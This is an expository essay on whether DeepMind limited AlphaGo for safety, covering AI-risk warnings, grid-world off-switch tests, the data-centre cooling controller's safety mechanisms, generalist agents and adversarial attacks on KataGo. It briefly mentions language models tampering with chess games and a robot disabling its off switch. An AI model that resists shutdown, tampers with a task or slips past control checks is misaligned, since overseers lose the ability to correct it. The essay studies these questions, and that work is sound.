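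DeepMind's programmers put the rule for resigning outside the search that chose AlphaGo's moves, so the program could not weigh the rule against the chance of winning. AlphaGo resigned when the highest average value of any available move fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10 percent chance of winning. A player who cared only about the result would never resign, because resigning gives up any remaining chance of winning and losing on the board is no worse. Omohundro's chess robot would have had a reason to remove such a rule. AlphaGo had the same kind of objective, but no move on the board could change the threshold.

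AlphaGo's moves could still influence the people who saw them. In *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020), Hansen Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum, discusses the 37th move as an example of machine creativity and writes that it changed how human players see the game. The effect was harmless, and AlphaGo could not have planned it, because neither its input nor its objective included what spectators thought.

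AlphaGo's objective, the result of the game, influenced which moves it chose but did not limit its available actions or its knowledge. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) describes how, in the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo played strange moves after falling behind and lost further points. This was probably because training scored every loss as −1, whether narrow or heavy. When AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was low, keeping the score close had no value under that objective, so it could throw away points on moves that would work only if Lee made a mistake. Its developers would presumably have preferred sensible play, but the only consequence was a worse game of Go.

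AlphaGo did not learn during a match. The search described in the *Nature* paper updates visit counts and averages in the tree but leaves the networks' weights fixed. The search results for one position helped with the next few moves, but they did not improve the networks for the next game. According to the British Go Association, the first 11 moves of the fourth game repeated those of the second. A professional commentator thought that Lee had become better at reading AlphaGo. Unlike Lee, AlphaGo could not adjust to its opponent between games. One of its researchers told the University of Toronto that the team would spend the following weeks studying the games to see how to improve it.

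AlphaGo did not learn during play. This also limited its knowledge, and it protected the other knowledge limit, because a system that keeps learning while people use it can pick up things its developers never chose to teach it. AlphaGo's developers decided what went into each version before it played, and they could test that version knowing its weights would be the same in the match. Even if AlphaGo had learned during play, it would have learned from Go positions and could have used the results only to choose Go moves.

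Either the knowledge limits or the action limit would have been enough to keep this program harmless. The knowledge limits came from the training data and the design of the input, so if DeepMind had somehow trained the same networks on the whole internet, only the action limit would have remained. Connecting the trained program to a keyboard would have removed the action limit, but the program could not have used the keyboard effectively without further training. The action limit was the more dependable of the two, because further training might have overcome the knowledge limits.

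Both limits were specific to the program DeepMind built. The training formulas refer to positions, moves and a result, and they would work for many other tasks. Programmers supplied the Go-specific parts, including the feature planes, the list of legal moves and the scoring method. Silver and colleagues describe their learning methods as general-purpose, and Google said after the match that it hoped to apply some of them to other problems. Anyone who replaced those parts and repeated the training could get a program for another game, as DeepMind later did.

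### How DeepMind ran the match

The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors spread over many machines. One master machine held the search tree and sent positions over a network to the others, which ran the neural networks or played fast games to the end and sent back the results. Google's announcement, reprinted in RealKM's *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, adds that the project made "extensive use of Google Cloud Platform", the company's service for renting out computing power. Given this setup, DeepMind probably did not keep AlphaGo safe by isolating it from the internet.

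During the match against Lee in Seoul, AlphaGo reportedly ran on Google's cloud servers in the United States, with both players' moves sent over a network. The published accounts don't describe the security of that connection. Google may well have protected it, but the purpose would have been to stop outsiders from interfering with the match rather than to restrict AlphaGo to playing Go.

Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, sat opposite Lee, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board and passed Lee's moves back to the program. He was there to relay moves, not as a safeguard who might refuse to carry them out. AlphaGo would have had the same choices if DeepMind had replaced him with a robot arm that accepted only the coordinates of a point. But if AlphaGo had controlled the arm's motors directly and had trained with them, its actions would have included movements that were not Go moves,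 which would have brought it much closer to Omohundro's robot.

Disconnecting AlphaGo from other machines would mostly have made it play worse. The single-machine and distributed versions could make the same moves, but the single-machine version was rated 250 points lower and lost 77 percent of the games between them.

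## Public warnings and DeepMind's reasons, 2014 to 2018

By the time AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned in public that AI might become dangerous. DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously and had signed an open letter about making AI safe. But no known statement by DeepMind gives the danger as a reason why AlphaGo played only Go, and the company's stated aim was to build AI that was as general as possible.

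### What Musk, Hawking and Gates had in mind

In August 2014, Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) quotes a tweet in which he urged people to be "super careful with AI". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reports that he also called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

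Musk said more on 24 October, when an audience member at an aerospace conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether the technology was close to being ready. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he guessed AI was "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international oversight. He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon he has summoned.

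The transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* includes a follow-up question about HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Musk said that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" next to the systems he meant. HAL can converse, read lips and run a ship, so Musk was thinking of something far more general than any program of 2014. His demon story also describes a barrier that fails. Anyone who took it literally would have little faith in confining a powerful general system, but the story has no obvious bearing on a program that can only place stones on a board.

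Hawking's best-known warning came on 2 December 2014. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about improvements to the equipment he used to speak, which included SwiftKey software that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. He said that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a system to redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, so that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

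Hawking excluded existing AI from this warning. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* quotes him at greater length, saying that the "primitive forms" people already had were very useful. His own word predictor was one of them, and by the same standard AlphaGo would have been another.

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in a Reddit question-and-answer session in January 2015 that he was concerned about superintelligence. He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and he expected the danger to come a few decades later. All three men were worried about future systems with very broad abilities, and none proposed keeping AI narrow as the answer.

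### The open letter and the ethics board

The open letter also dates from January 2015. Its signatories asked for more research to make "increasingly capable AI systems" robust and beneficial, and wrote that these systems "must do what we want them to do". The physicist Marcelo Gleiser quotes these words in WJCT's *Is The Fear Of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, a commentary of March 2016. He lists Musk, Hawking and Bostrom among the signatories, along with all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman). Musk also gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to safety researchers, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In the passage Gleiser quotes, the signatories assume that AI will become more capable and ask for research on controlling it, so a developer could sign that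 and still build the most general system it could.

Legg had voiced his concerns before Musk spoke at MIT. TechRadar's *Why DeepMind's triumph over humanity should both excite and terrify you* quotes a 2011 interview in which he said that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He called this his "number one risk for this century". He also gave a 50 percent chance of human-level general AI by 2028, barring a major war or disaster.

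Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported 400 million pounds. According to TechRadar, DeepMind demanded as part of the deal that Google set up a board to review the safety and ethics of AI and devise rules for how Google could use the technology. Later that year, 9to5Google reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was setting up the board inside Google. Such a board restricts what a company does with its AI rather than what the AI is able to do, although it could presumably have recommended limits on the AI itself.

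Little is public about what the board did. Sebastian Mallaby describes one meeting at SpaceX in his history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a book review on the forum LessWrong. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. When they later backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory founded in December 2015, Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. According to the review, the rivalry mattered to him because he had hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, an idea people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project.

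Musk did not trust Hassabis to lead such a team. Documents from his later lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, include a line that sees a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slows Hassabis down, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Yet Musk's answer, OpenAI, was not meant to keep AI narrow either. Its explicit goal, according to The New York Times, was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control.

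### AlphaGo in the news, March 2016

During the match, journalists linked the warnings to AlphaGo. On 12 March, the day AlphaGo won its third game, AFP published *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016), which carried the advice to "keep an eye on AI". *Rise of the Machines* recalled Hawking's fear that computers might one day use weapons people could not understand to subdue them. Stuart Russell told Le Roux that AlphaGo's win showed existing methods were more powerful than researchers had thought, which made the long-term outcome a more urgent concern. He called for a new discipline of research to keep increasingly powerful systems "completely under human control". Russell was concerned about the methods and how fast they were improving, and did not suggest that AlphaGo itself might escape human control.

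TechRadar acknowledged that AlphaGo was narrow, but described narrow AI as a necessary step towards general AI. It then linked general AI to human extinction through Hawking's argument on Reddit that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. Hawking's argument is close to Omohundro's about the chess robot, and both depend on a system that can act in the wider world.

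An essayist on the academic news site The Conversation wrote that the match had "reignited fears" like Musk's and gave a more specific reason for them. A program that learns by playing itself explores strategies that no person would consider, so its developers can't predict what it will find. In Go, this led to the surprising move in the second game. A program trained to make money on the stock market might discover forms of price manipulation that are illegal, or that nobody has yet thought to ban.

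The trading example shows why a short list of permitted actions can be a weak safeguard. A trading program could have as few possible actions as AlphaGo, perhaps only buying, selling or waiting, but each order changes the prices that other people pay. The essayist suggested asking whether one would put a "sociopathic genius" in charge of a process, and thought the answer might be yes for chess and Go.

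### The sceptics

Many researchers thought the alarm was misplaced. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, told Le Roux that he saw no reason to speak of fears. He thought the result raised hopes for fields such as health and space exploration. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, had told the BBC in 2014 that people would stay in charge of the technology for a "decently long time". But he also expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades and admitted that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or destroy them.

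Gleiser argued that games have fixed rules, while in the real world the rules are often loose and unexpected events keep upsetting plans. A program must adapt to cope with such conditions, and he doubted that it could easily transfer adaptability from a game. He quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who said the real question was whether DeepMind's technology could work outside games. Gleiser concluded that people could "sleep in peace for the foreseeable future" while they worked on safeguards.

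In Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016), a blogger argued that when two otherwise equal devices compete at a well-defined task, the more streamlined one wins, because abilities the task does not require are a burden. A hoe digs up roots better than a handaxe but is worse at cutting wood. On this view, people lose to machines at Go because people are good at too many other things, and a program's narrowness helps it win.

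The sceptics were right about AlphaGo, but they also predicted that the step from games to broad ability would take a long time, and their wider reassurance depended on that forecast, which has held up less well. Within seven years, language models could write code and converse about almost any subject, although they came from a different line of research. The argument about hoes and handaxes is more useful here because it explains AlphaGo's narrowness without reference to safety, since a team that wants to win at Go has no reason to spend effort on anything else.

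### What DeepMind wanted

DeepMind's stated goals went well beyond Go. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an account of relations between the two companies, Hassabis proposed in August 2010 that researchers pursue artificial general intelligence by borrowing the brain's broad methods. He compared copying the brain's physical wiring to trying to understand a spreadsheet program by examining a computer's transistors.

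Hassabis (2016) set out DeepMind's aims in a lecture at Oxford on 24 February, two weeks before AlphaGo's match with Lee. He compared DeepMind, which had about 200 research scientists and engineers, to the Apollo programme. The company's mission was first to solve intelligence and then to use that "to solve everything else". He said that DeepMind wanted learning algorithms that could work across a wide range of tasks without changes. He contrasted these with narrow AI, which he said fails badly when something unexpected happens.

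Hassabis's example of a narrow system was Deep Blue, which could not even have played noughts and crosses unless somebody reprogrammed it from scratch. When it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Hassabis was more impressed by Kasparov, who could do many other things as well. Hassabis, then, saw narrowness as a defect that DeepMind was trying to overcome.

AlphaGo did not pass this test itself, since it couldn't play noughts and crosses either. Hassabis was claiming that the method of learning was general. DeepMind had already built a more general system, which played games on the Atari 2600, a console popular in the 1980s. It received only the pixels on the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and learned to raise the score. Hassabis said that after a day of training it played *Space Invaders* better than any person could. DeepMind required the same learning system,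 with the same settings, to handle every game. AlphaGo used hand-made Go features, so in this respect it was a step back towards specialisation. It seems unlikely that DeepMind took that step out of fear, since it was showing off the more general system on the same stage.

Hassabis gave practical reasons for working with games. Researchers can generate as much training data as they like and run thousands or millions of copies in parallel. Scores make progress easy to measure. Other people designed the games, so DeepMind's researchers could not unconsciously devise tests that suited their own algorithms.

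He also described a restriction that DeepMind imposed deliberately. A program that plays a computer game could in principle read the game's internal memory, which holds information hidden from players. DeepMind treated its programs as virtual robots and let them receive only what their "sensors" would show. The purpose was to stop the programs from cheating, which would have misled the researchers about their progress, although the restriction looks like a security measure because it limits what a program can reach.

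According to TechRadar, Hassabis told journalists during the match with Lee that beating games was "fun and exciting", but that DeepMind was concentrating on areas such as healthcare and recommendation systems. The *Nature* paper on AlphaGo ends with the hope of reaching human-level performance in other fields that seem intractable.

These statements do not rule out that somebody at DeepMind was privately glad that AlphaGo could only play Go. But the founders' fears are not enough evidence that DeepMind confined it for safety, because they responded to those fears with an ethics board, a call for research and the hope of a single leading team. A safety motive is also not needed to explain the design, since DeepMind set out to build a program that played Go. The belief probably arose because news stories described the warnings and the match together.

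DeepMind also had good reason to publicize a safety restriction if it had made one. When it did restrict a narrow system for safety, in 2018, it put the word "safety" in the announcement's title.

### Safety tests in grid worlds

DeepMind's safety researchers were meanwhile studying what learning programs do when their objectives leave something out. In 2017 they ran such programs in grid worlds, simple games on a board of squares. Meyer (2017) reports in *Alphabet’s DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break* that DeepMind wanted to find out how to turn off a program that was becoming dangerous, how to prevent unintended side effects of its main task, and how to make sure it could adapt when conditions differed from those in training.

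A program can cause side effects when its score leaves something out. Suppose it earns points for reaching a certain square quickly, and a box blocks the shortest path. It can push the box into a corner, where nobody can ever move it again, or lose a few points by going round. If the score does not account for the box, training favours pushing it. The designers know what they left out of the score, so they can see the damage and compare how often different programs cause it.

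A program might resist being turned off, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot. A grid world can include a square that represents the off switch and a way to disable it, which gives the program a choice that AlphaGo never had. The researchers deliberately gave their programs the chance to misbehave in a game where doing so did no harm. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a training method produces bad behaviour, but it gives weaker evidence about systems in the real world, where the possible side effects are too numerous to list in advance.

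That year DeepMind and OpenAI also developed an algorithm that infers what people want from their judgments about which of two proposed behaviours is better. This addresses the gap in the objective directly, because people can reject behaviour that traps the box even if they hadn't thought about boxes beforehand. Like the grid-world tests, it was an attempt to make a system behave well even though it was able to misbehave.

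### The data-centre cooling controller

DeepMind's most practical work on restricting a system concerned the cooling of Google's data centres. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat from thousands of servers. This equipment interacts with the weather and the building in complicated ways, so no fixed set of rules works well everywhere.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version of the system. DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, power use and pump speeds. One set of networks predicted the building's energy efficiency. Two other sets predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check whether an action would break an operating limit. In a live test, the system reduced the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

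The saving on a data centre's total electricity use is much smaller. Engineers measure efficiency by dividing the energy the building uses by the energy its computers use, a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE). A PUE of 1.12 means that cooling and other overheads add 12 percent to the computers' consumption. Evans and Gao report that the overhead fell by 15 percent. In a building with a PUE of 1.12, that would lower the PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6 percent of the building's electricity. For a company that used 4.4 million megawatt-hours in 2014, even this is a lot of electricity.

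Operators had to vet the system's recommendations and carry them out themselves. They found that this took too much effort and asked whether the software could do it. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced in August 2018 that it now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. It repeats the following steps every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

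1. The system, which runs on Google's cloud servers, receives a snapshot of the cooling equipment from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It chooses the actions with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy its safety constraints.
4. It sends them to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own constraints before putting them into effect.

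The constraints are essential because the objective alone would be dangerous. Switching the cooling off uses the least energy, so a system designed only to minimize energy use would tend to do that. Like the chess robot, the controller has a goal that leaves out some of what its owners value. It also shows that a narrow system can do damage without leaving its task, since a bad cooling setting is enough to overheat the servers.

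Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions that the AI has little confidence in |
| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against constraints in the cloud and again in the data centre |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violations of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation |
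| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Constant communication | Keeps the AI in the cloud in contact with the physical equipment |
| Rules and heuristics | Provide a conventional way of running the cooling without the AI |
| Human override | Gives operators' commands priority over the AI's |

Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification restrict the controller's actions beforehand. Most of the others detect trouble or help operators and conventional software take over. Two-layer verification is valuable because the local control system could reject a risky setting even if the neural networks wrongly predicted that it would be safe. But a faulty sensor might cause errors in both layers if both relied on its readings.

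DeepMind also deliberately confined the controller to a narrower range of operating conditions than it could have used, a restriction that is not among the eight. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability. For AlphaGo, there is no similar statement in which the developers name a limit, give safety as the reason and acknowledge what they gave up.

The controller improved on past performance by 12 percent when it launched and by about 30 percent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to its training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. One operator was amazed to see the controller use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Like AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee, this strategy stayed within the permitted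 actions.

The 40 percent saving reported in 2016 and the 30 percent saving reported in 2018 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show how much energy saving was given up for safety. The 2016 figure is the reduction in cooling energy during a test, while the 2018 figure is the reduction in energy needed for a given amount of cooling, compared with a historical baseline. Both figures come from DeepMind and Google. Gamble and Gao say that the controller was operating safely, but they do not report how often it broke a constraint or how often operators took over, so outsiders cannot judge how much it relied on the safety mechanisms. They expected to widen its operating range as the technology matured.

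### Musk's claim about Google's servers

Four months before that announcement, Musk had described DeepMind's work in the data centres as a threat in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a documentary by Chris Paine released in April 2018. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, reports his remarks in the film about "godlike" superintelligence. Musk singled out DeepMind and said that its AI had administrator-level access to Google's servers so that it could save energy. GeekWire quotes him as saying that with "a little software update" the AI could take control of "the whole Google system".

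Musk was right that DeepMind's software was connected to the data centres. Gamble and Gao's performance graph begins in September 2017, so the controller was probably already sending commands to cooling equipment when the film appeared. The public did not yet know this, but a Bloomberg story from July 2016 may have given the same impression. *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI*, published by Data Center Knowledge, described the AI as saving power by "manipulating computer servers" and related equipment.

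That phrase is the journalist's. In the same story, Hassabis says the system controlled about 120 variables, and he names fans, cooling systems and windows. Even "controlled" seems too strong for 2016, since Gamble and Gao say operators were still implementing its recommendations by hand. Neither of DeepMind's two announcements mentions or explicitly rules out access to the servers' software or stored data, but changing a pump's speed doesn't require an administrator's password for the computers it cools. The published accounts therefore don't support Musk's claim about access.

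Musk's point about the software update is harder to dismiss, because a system's owner can always remove a limit it installed. DeepMind was already planning to loosen the controller's operating range. But an update that only connected the controller to Google's servers would not have taught it how to use them, since it had learned from temperatures, pressures and pump speeds. Taking over Google would have required a different AI as well as new connections, and the engineers installing them would already have needed the access that worried Musk.

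## Game programs become more general, 2017 to 2022

AlphaGo's programmers had given it a lot of information about Go, including the rules, records of human games and hand-made features of the board. Between 2017 and 2022, DeepMind built four systems that needed less and less of this. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, AlphaZero's method also worked for chess and shogi, MuZero learned a substitute for the rules, and Gato performed hundreds of tasks with one network. The first three kept limits on their actions about as strict as AlphaGo's, but Gato did not.

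### AlphaGo Zero learns without human games

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero. Its network started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. The input was the recent positions of the stones, without hand-made features such as the number of liberties. A single network replaced AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer played fast games to the end.

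The main change was in what the network learned from self-play. AlphaGo's training had made every move in a won game more probable, including the bad ones. AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move, and the network learned to imitate the search. A search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so imitating it improves the network, and the better network then improves the next search. Training minimises

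(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's prediction of it. For each move *a*, π(a) is the probability the search assigns based on visit counts, and p(a) is the probability the network assigns. The last term penalizes large weights *θ*.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The middle term is then 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network matched the search. Training therefore shifts probability towards the second move, whether the player went on to win or lose.

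AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days, and it won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had been trained partly on human games and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

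Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games that had helped AlphaGo, but this gave it no new kind of action. Programmers still supplied the rules and the set of legal moves in each position, and these, rather than the human games, confined both programs to Go. AlphaGo Zero also had less information about the outside world than AlphaGo, whose policy network had at least been a statistical model of human players.

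### AlphaZero separates the algorithm from the trained program

Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Chess can end in a draw, so the network predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had multiplied its training data by rotating and reflecting Go positions, but AlphaZero did not, because chess pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random exploration, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

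DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the leading shogi program, Elmo, in less than two. The fully trained networks then played matches of 100 games, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
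| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so their match does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, but AlphaZero searched much more selectively.

*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game. The chess instance learned only from chess positions and could output only chess moves, so it was as narrow as AlphaGo.

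This distinction matters for safety because anyone who inspected the chess instance could be confident that it would only ever play chess, but they would not have learned what someone else might train with the same algorithm. The algorithm needed only the rules of a new game and enough computing power.

### MuZero learns a substitute for the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game in three ways. They determined the position after each hypothetical move, which moves were legal there and whether the game had ended. A robot or an industrial plant doesn't come with a complete set of rules, so the same search could not work there. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with three functions that MuZero learns:

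1. The representation function turns recent board positions or screen images into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The prediction function estimates from a hidden state which actions are promising and how well the game will go.

The search applies the second and third functions repeatedly to explore possible futures. In training, MuZero makes predictions for five successive steps, which are then corrected using the actual rewards, the results and the recommendations of its searches. The hidden state has to hold only the information that helps with these predictions, so it need not resemble a board.

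In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's rating with less computation per position, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari games. Its median score across these games was 2,041, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, but it scored no points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753.

MuZero weakens one of Jan Broersen's arguments against the chess robot. Broersen said that a program's designers lay out the possibilities it works through. MuZero's designers chose which actions it could take, but it learned the consequences of those actions from experience. If the same method were trained in a richer environment where being switched off affected its score, it could learn that a certain action prevents a switch-off. DeepMind's training environments contained only the games, so MuZero could not learn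 this.

MuZero kept the limit on actions but applied it in fewer places than AlphaZero. AlphaZero removed illegal moves throughout its search tree, while MuZero removed them only from the real position at the start of the search, so the later positions it imagined could involve illegal moves. The network quickly learned to give those moves very low probabilities, and MuZero could never play one in the real game. In the Atari games, it had at most 18 actions to choose from.

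### Gato puts many tasks in one network

In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network, Gato, on 604 tasks. It had about 1.2 billion weights and could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm.

Gato works like a language model. Its developers converted text, button presses and robot data into whole numbers called tokens, and divided images into small patches of pixels. The network learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action, but not images or other observations. Pieces of text have numbers from 0 to 31,999, button presses from 0 to 1,023, and continuous quantities, such as the forces at a robot's joints, from 32,000 to 33,023. Because the ranges for text and button presses overlap, the same number can stand for part of a word or a button press, depending on the software that receives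 it.

Most of Gato's training data came from specialist programs that had each learned one task or a few related ones. DeepMind recorded what these programs did, kept mainly the successful attempts and trained Gato to imitate them, so Gato learned without trial and error of its own. DeepMind also added text and captioned images to the training data, much of it from the web. Gato did not search ahead. For control tasks, DeepMind usually began with a recorded demonstration so that Gato could infer which task to do.

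Gato scored over 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the specialist is 100. It reached at least the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design trained only on Atari beat that average in 44. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. Training on many tasks helped Gato learn some new ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded 60 percent of the time, against 0.5 percent for a network trained on those demonstrations alone. The broader training did not help with a boxing game that the developers had held back. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) called Gato the first big attempt at a unified model for agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, but noted that it did not yet benefit fully from sharing one network.

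Gato is where the action limit weakened:

| System | What one trained network did | Outputs available to it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Played Go | A point on the board, pass or resign |
| AlphaZero | Played chess, shogi or Go | Legal moves in that game |
| MuZero | Played one board game or one Atari game | Legal moves, or up to 18 controls |
| Gato | 604 tasks | Text, button presses and robot movements |

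When Gato plays an Atari game, the surrounding software turns its output into button presses, so it can do nothing else at that moment. An engineer can remove this restriction by changing the software, without retraining the network. AlphaGo would have produced meaningless movements if connected to a crane, but Gato had learned to control a robot arm and could do so once connected to one. Because Gato was also trained on web text, its knowledge was much less limited than AlphaGo's.

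Reed and colleagues recognised some of the risks, including that behaviour from one task, such as fighting in arcade games, might appear in the wrong context. They considered the tools for reducing such harms underdeveloped and did not release Gato to users. Gato was too weak to be very dangerous, but a trained copy of AlphaZero could not have had this problem because it had only one task.

### General-purpose models and board games

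Gato's training tasks did not include Go, chess or shogi, so its results don't show whether one network could play Go as well as AlphaZero while also doing unrelated work. Later work on generalist agents has mostly gone in other directions. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) starts with a language model that also accepts images, then trains it to control robots, play video games and operate software. The resulting agent outperformed or came close to specialised systems on many tests. *OmniActor* (2025) describes several other agents of this type for screens and robots. Their developers start with a general-purpose model and add ways for it to act, whereas DeepMind started with a program for one game and widened the method.

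A general-purpose language model can play a board game by writing its moves as text. Nothing in the model restricts it to legal moves, or to moves at all, so the software that reads its replies has to impose any limit on its actions. AlphaZero had no output that could tamper with the game, but a language model that can run commands on the computer hosting the game can do so, and some have in chess experiments.

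### How trained opponents beat KataGo

Strictly limiting a program's actions does not make it reliable at its task. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by a method similar to AlphaZero's.

The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so its training rewarded exploiting KataGo rather than playing well in general. Its search queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights. The researchers started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

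The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The weakness was rather technical, and after a simple rule against early passing fixed it, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

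The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games. With 10 million simulations, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

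The adversary was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, but people could learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and he also won after giving the program nine free moves. Other players used the strategy against several other strong Go programs. The adversary did much worse when it faced programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo.

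KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The resulting network reliably beat the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was an arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a stronger adversary then trained against KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. New adversaries beat all three. The win rates below depend on how much KataGo searched:

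| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race, against the final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
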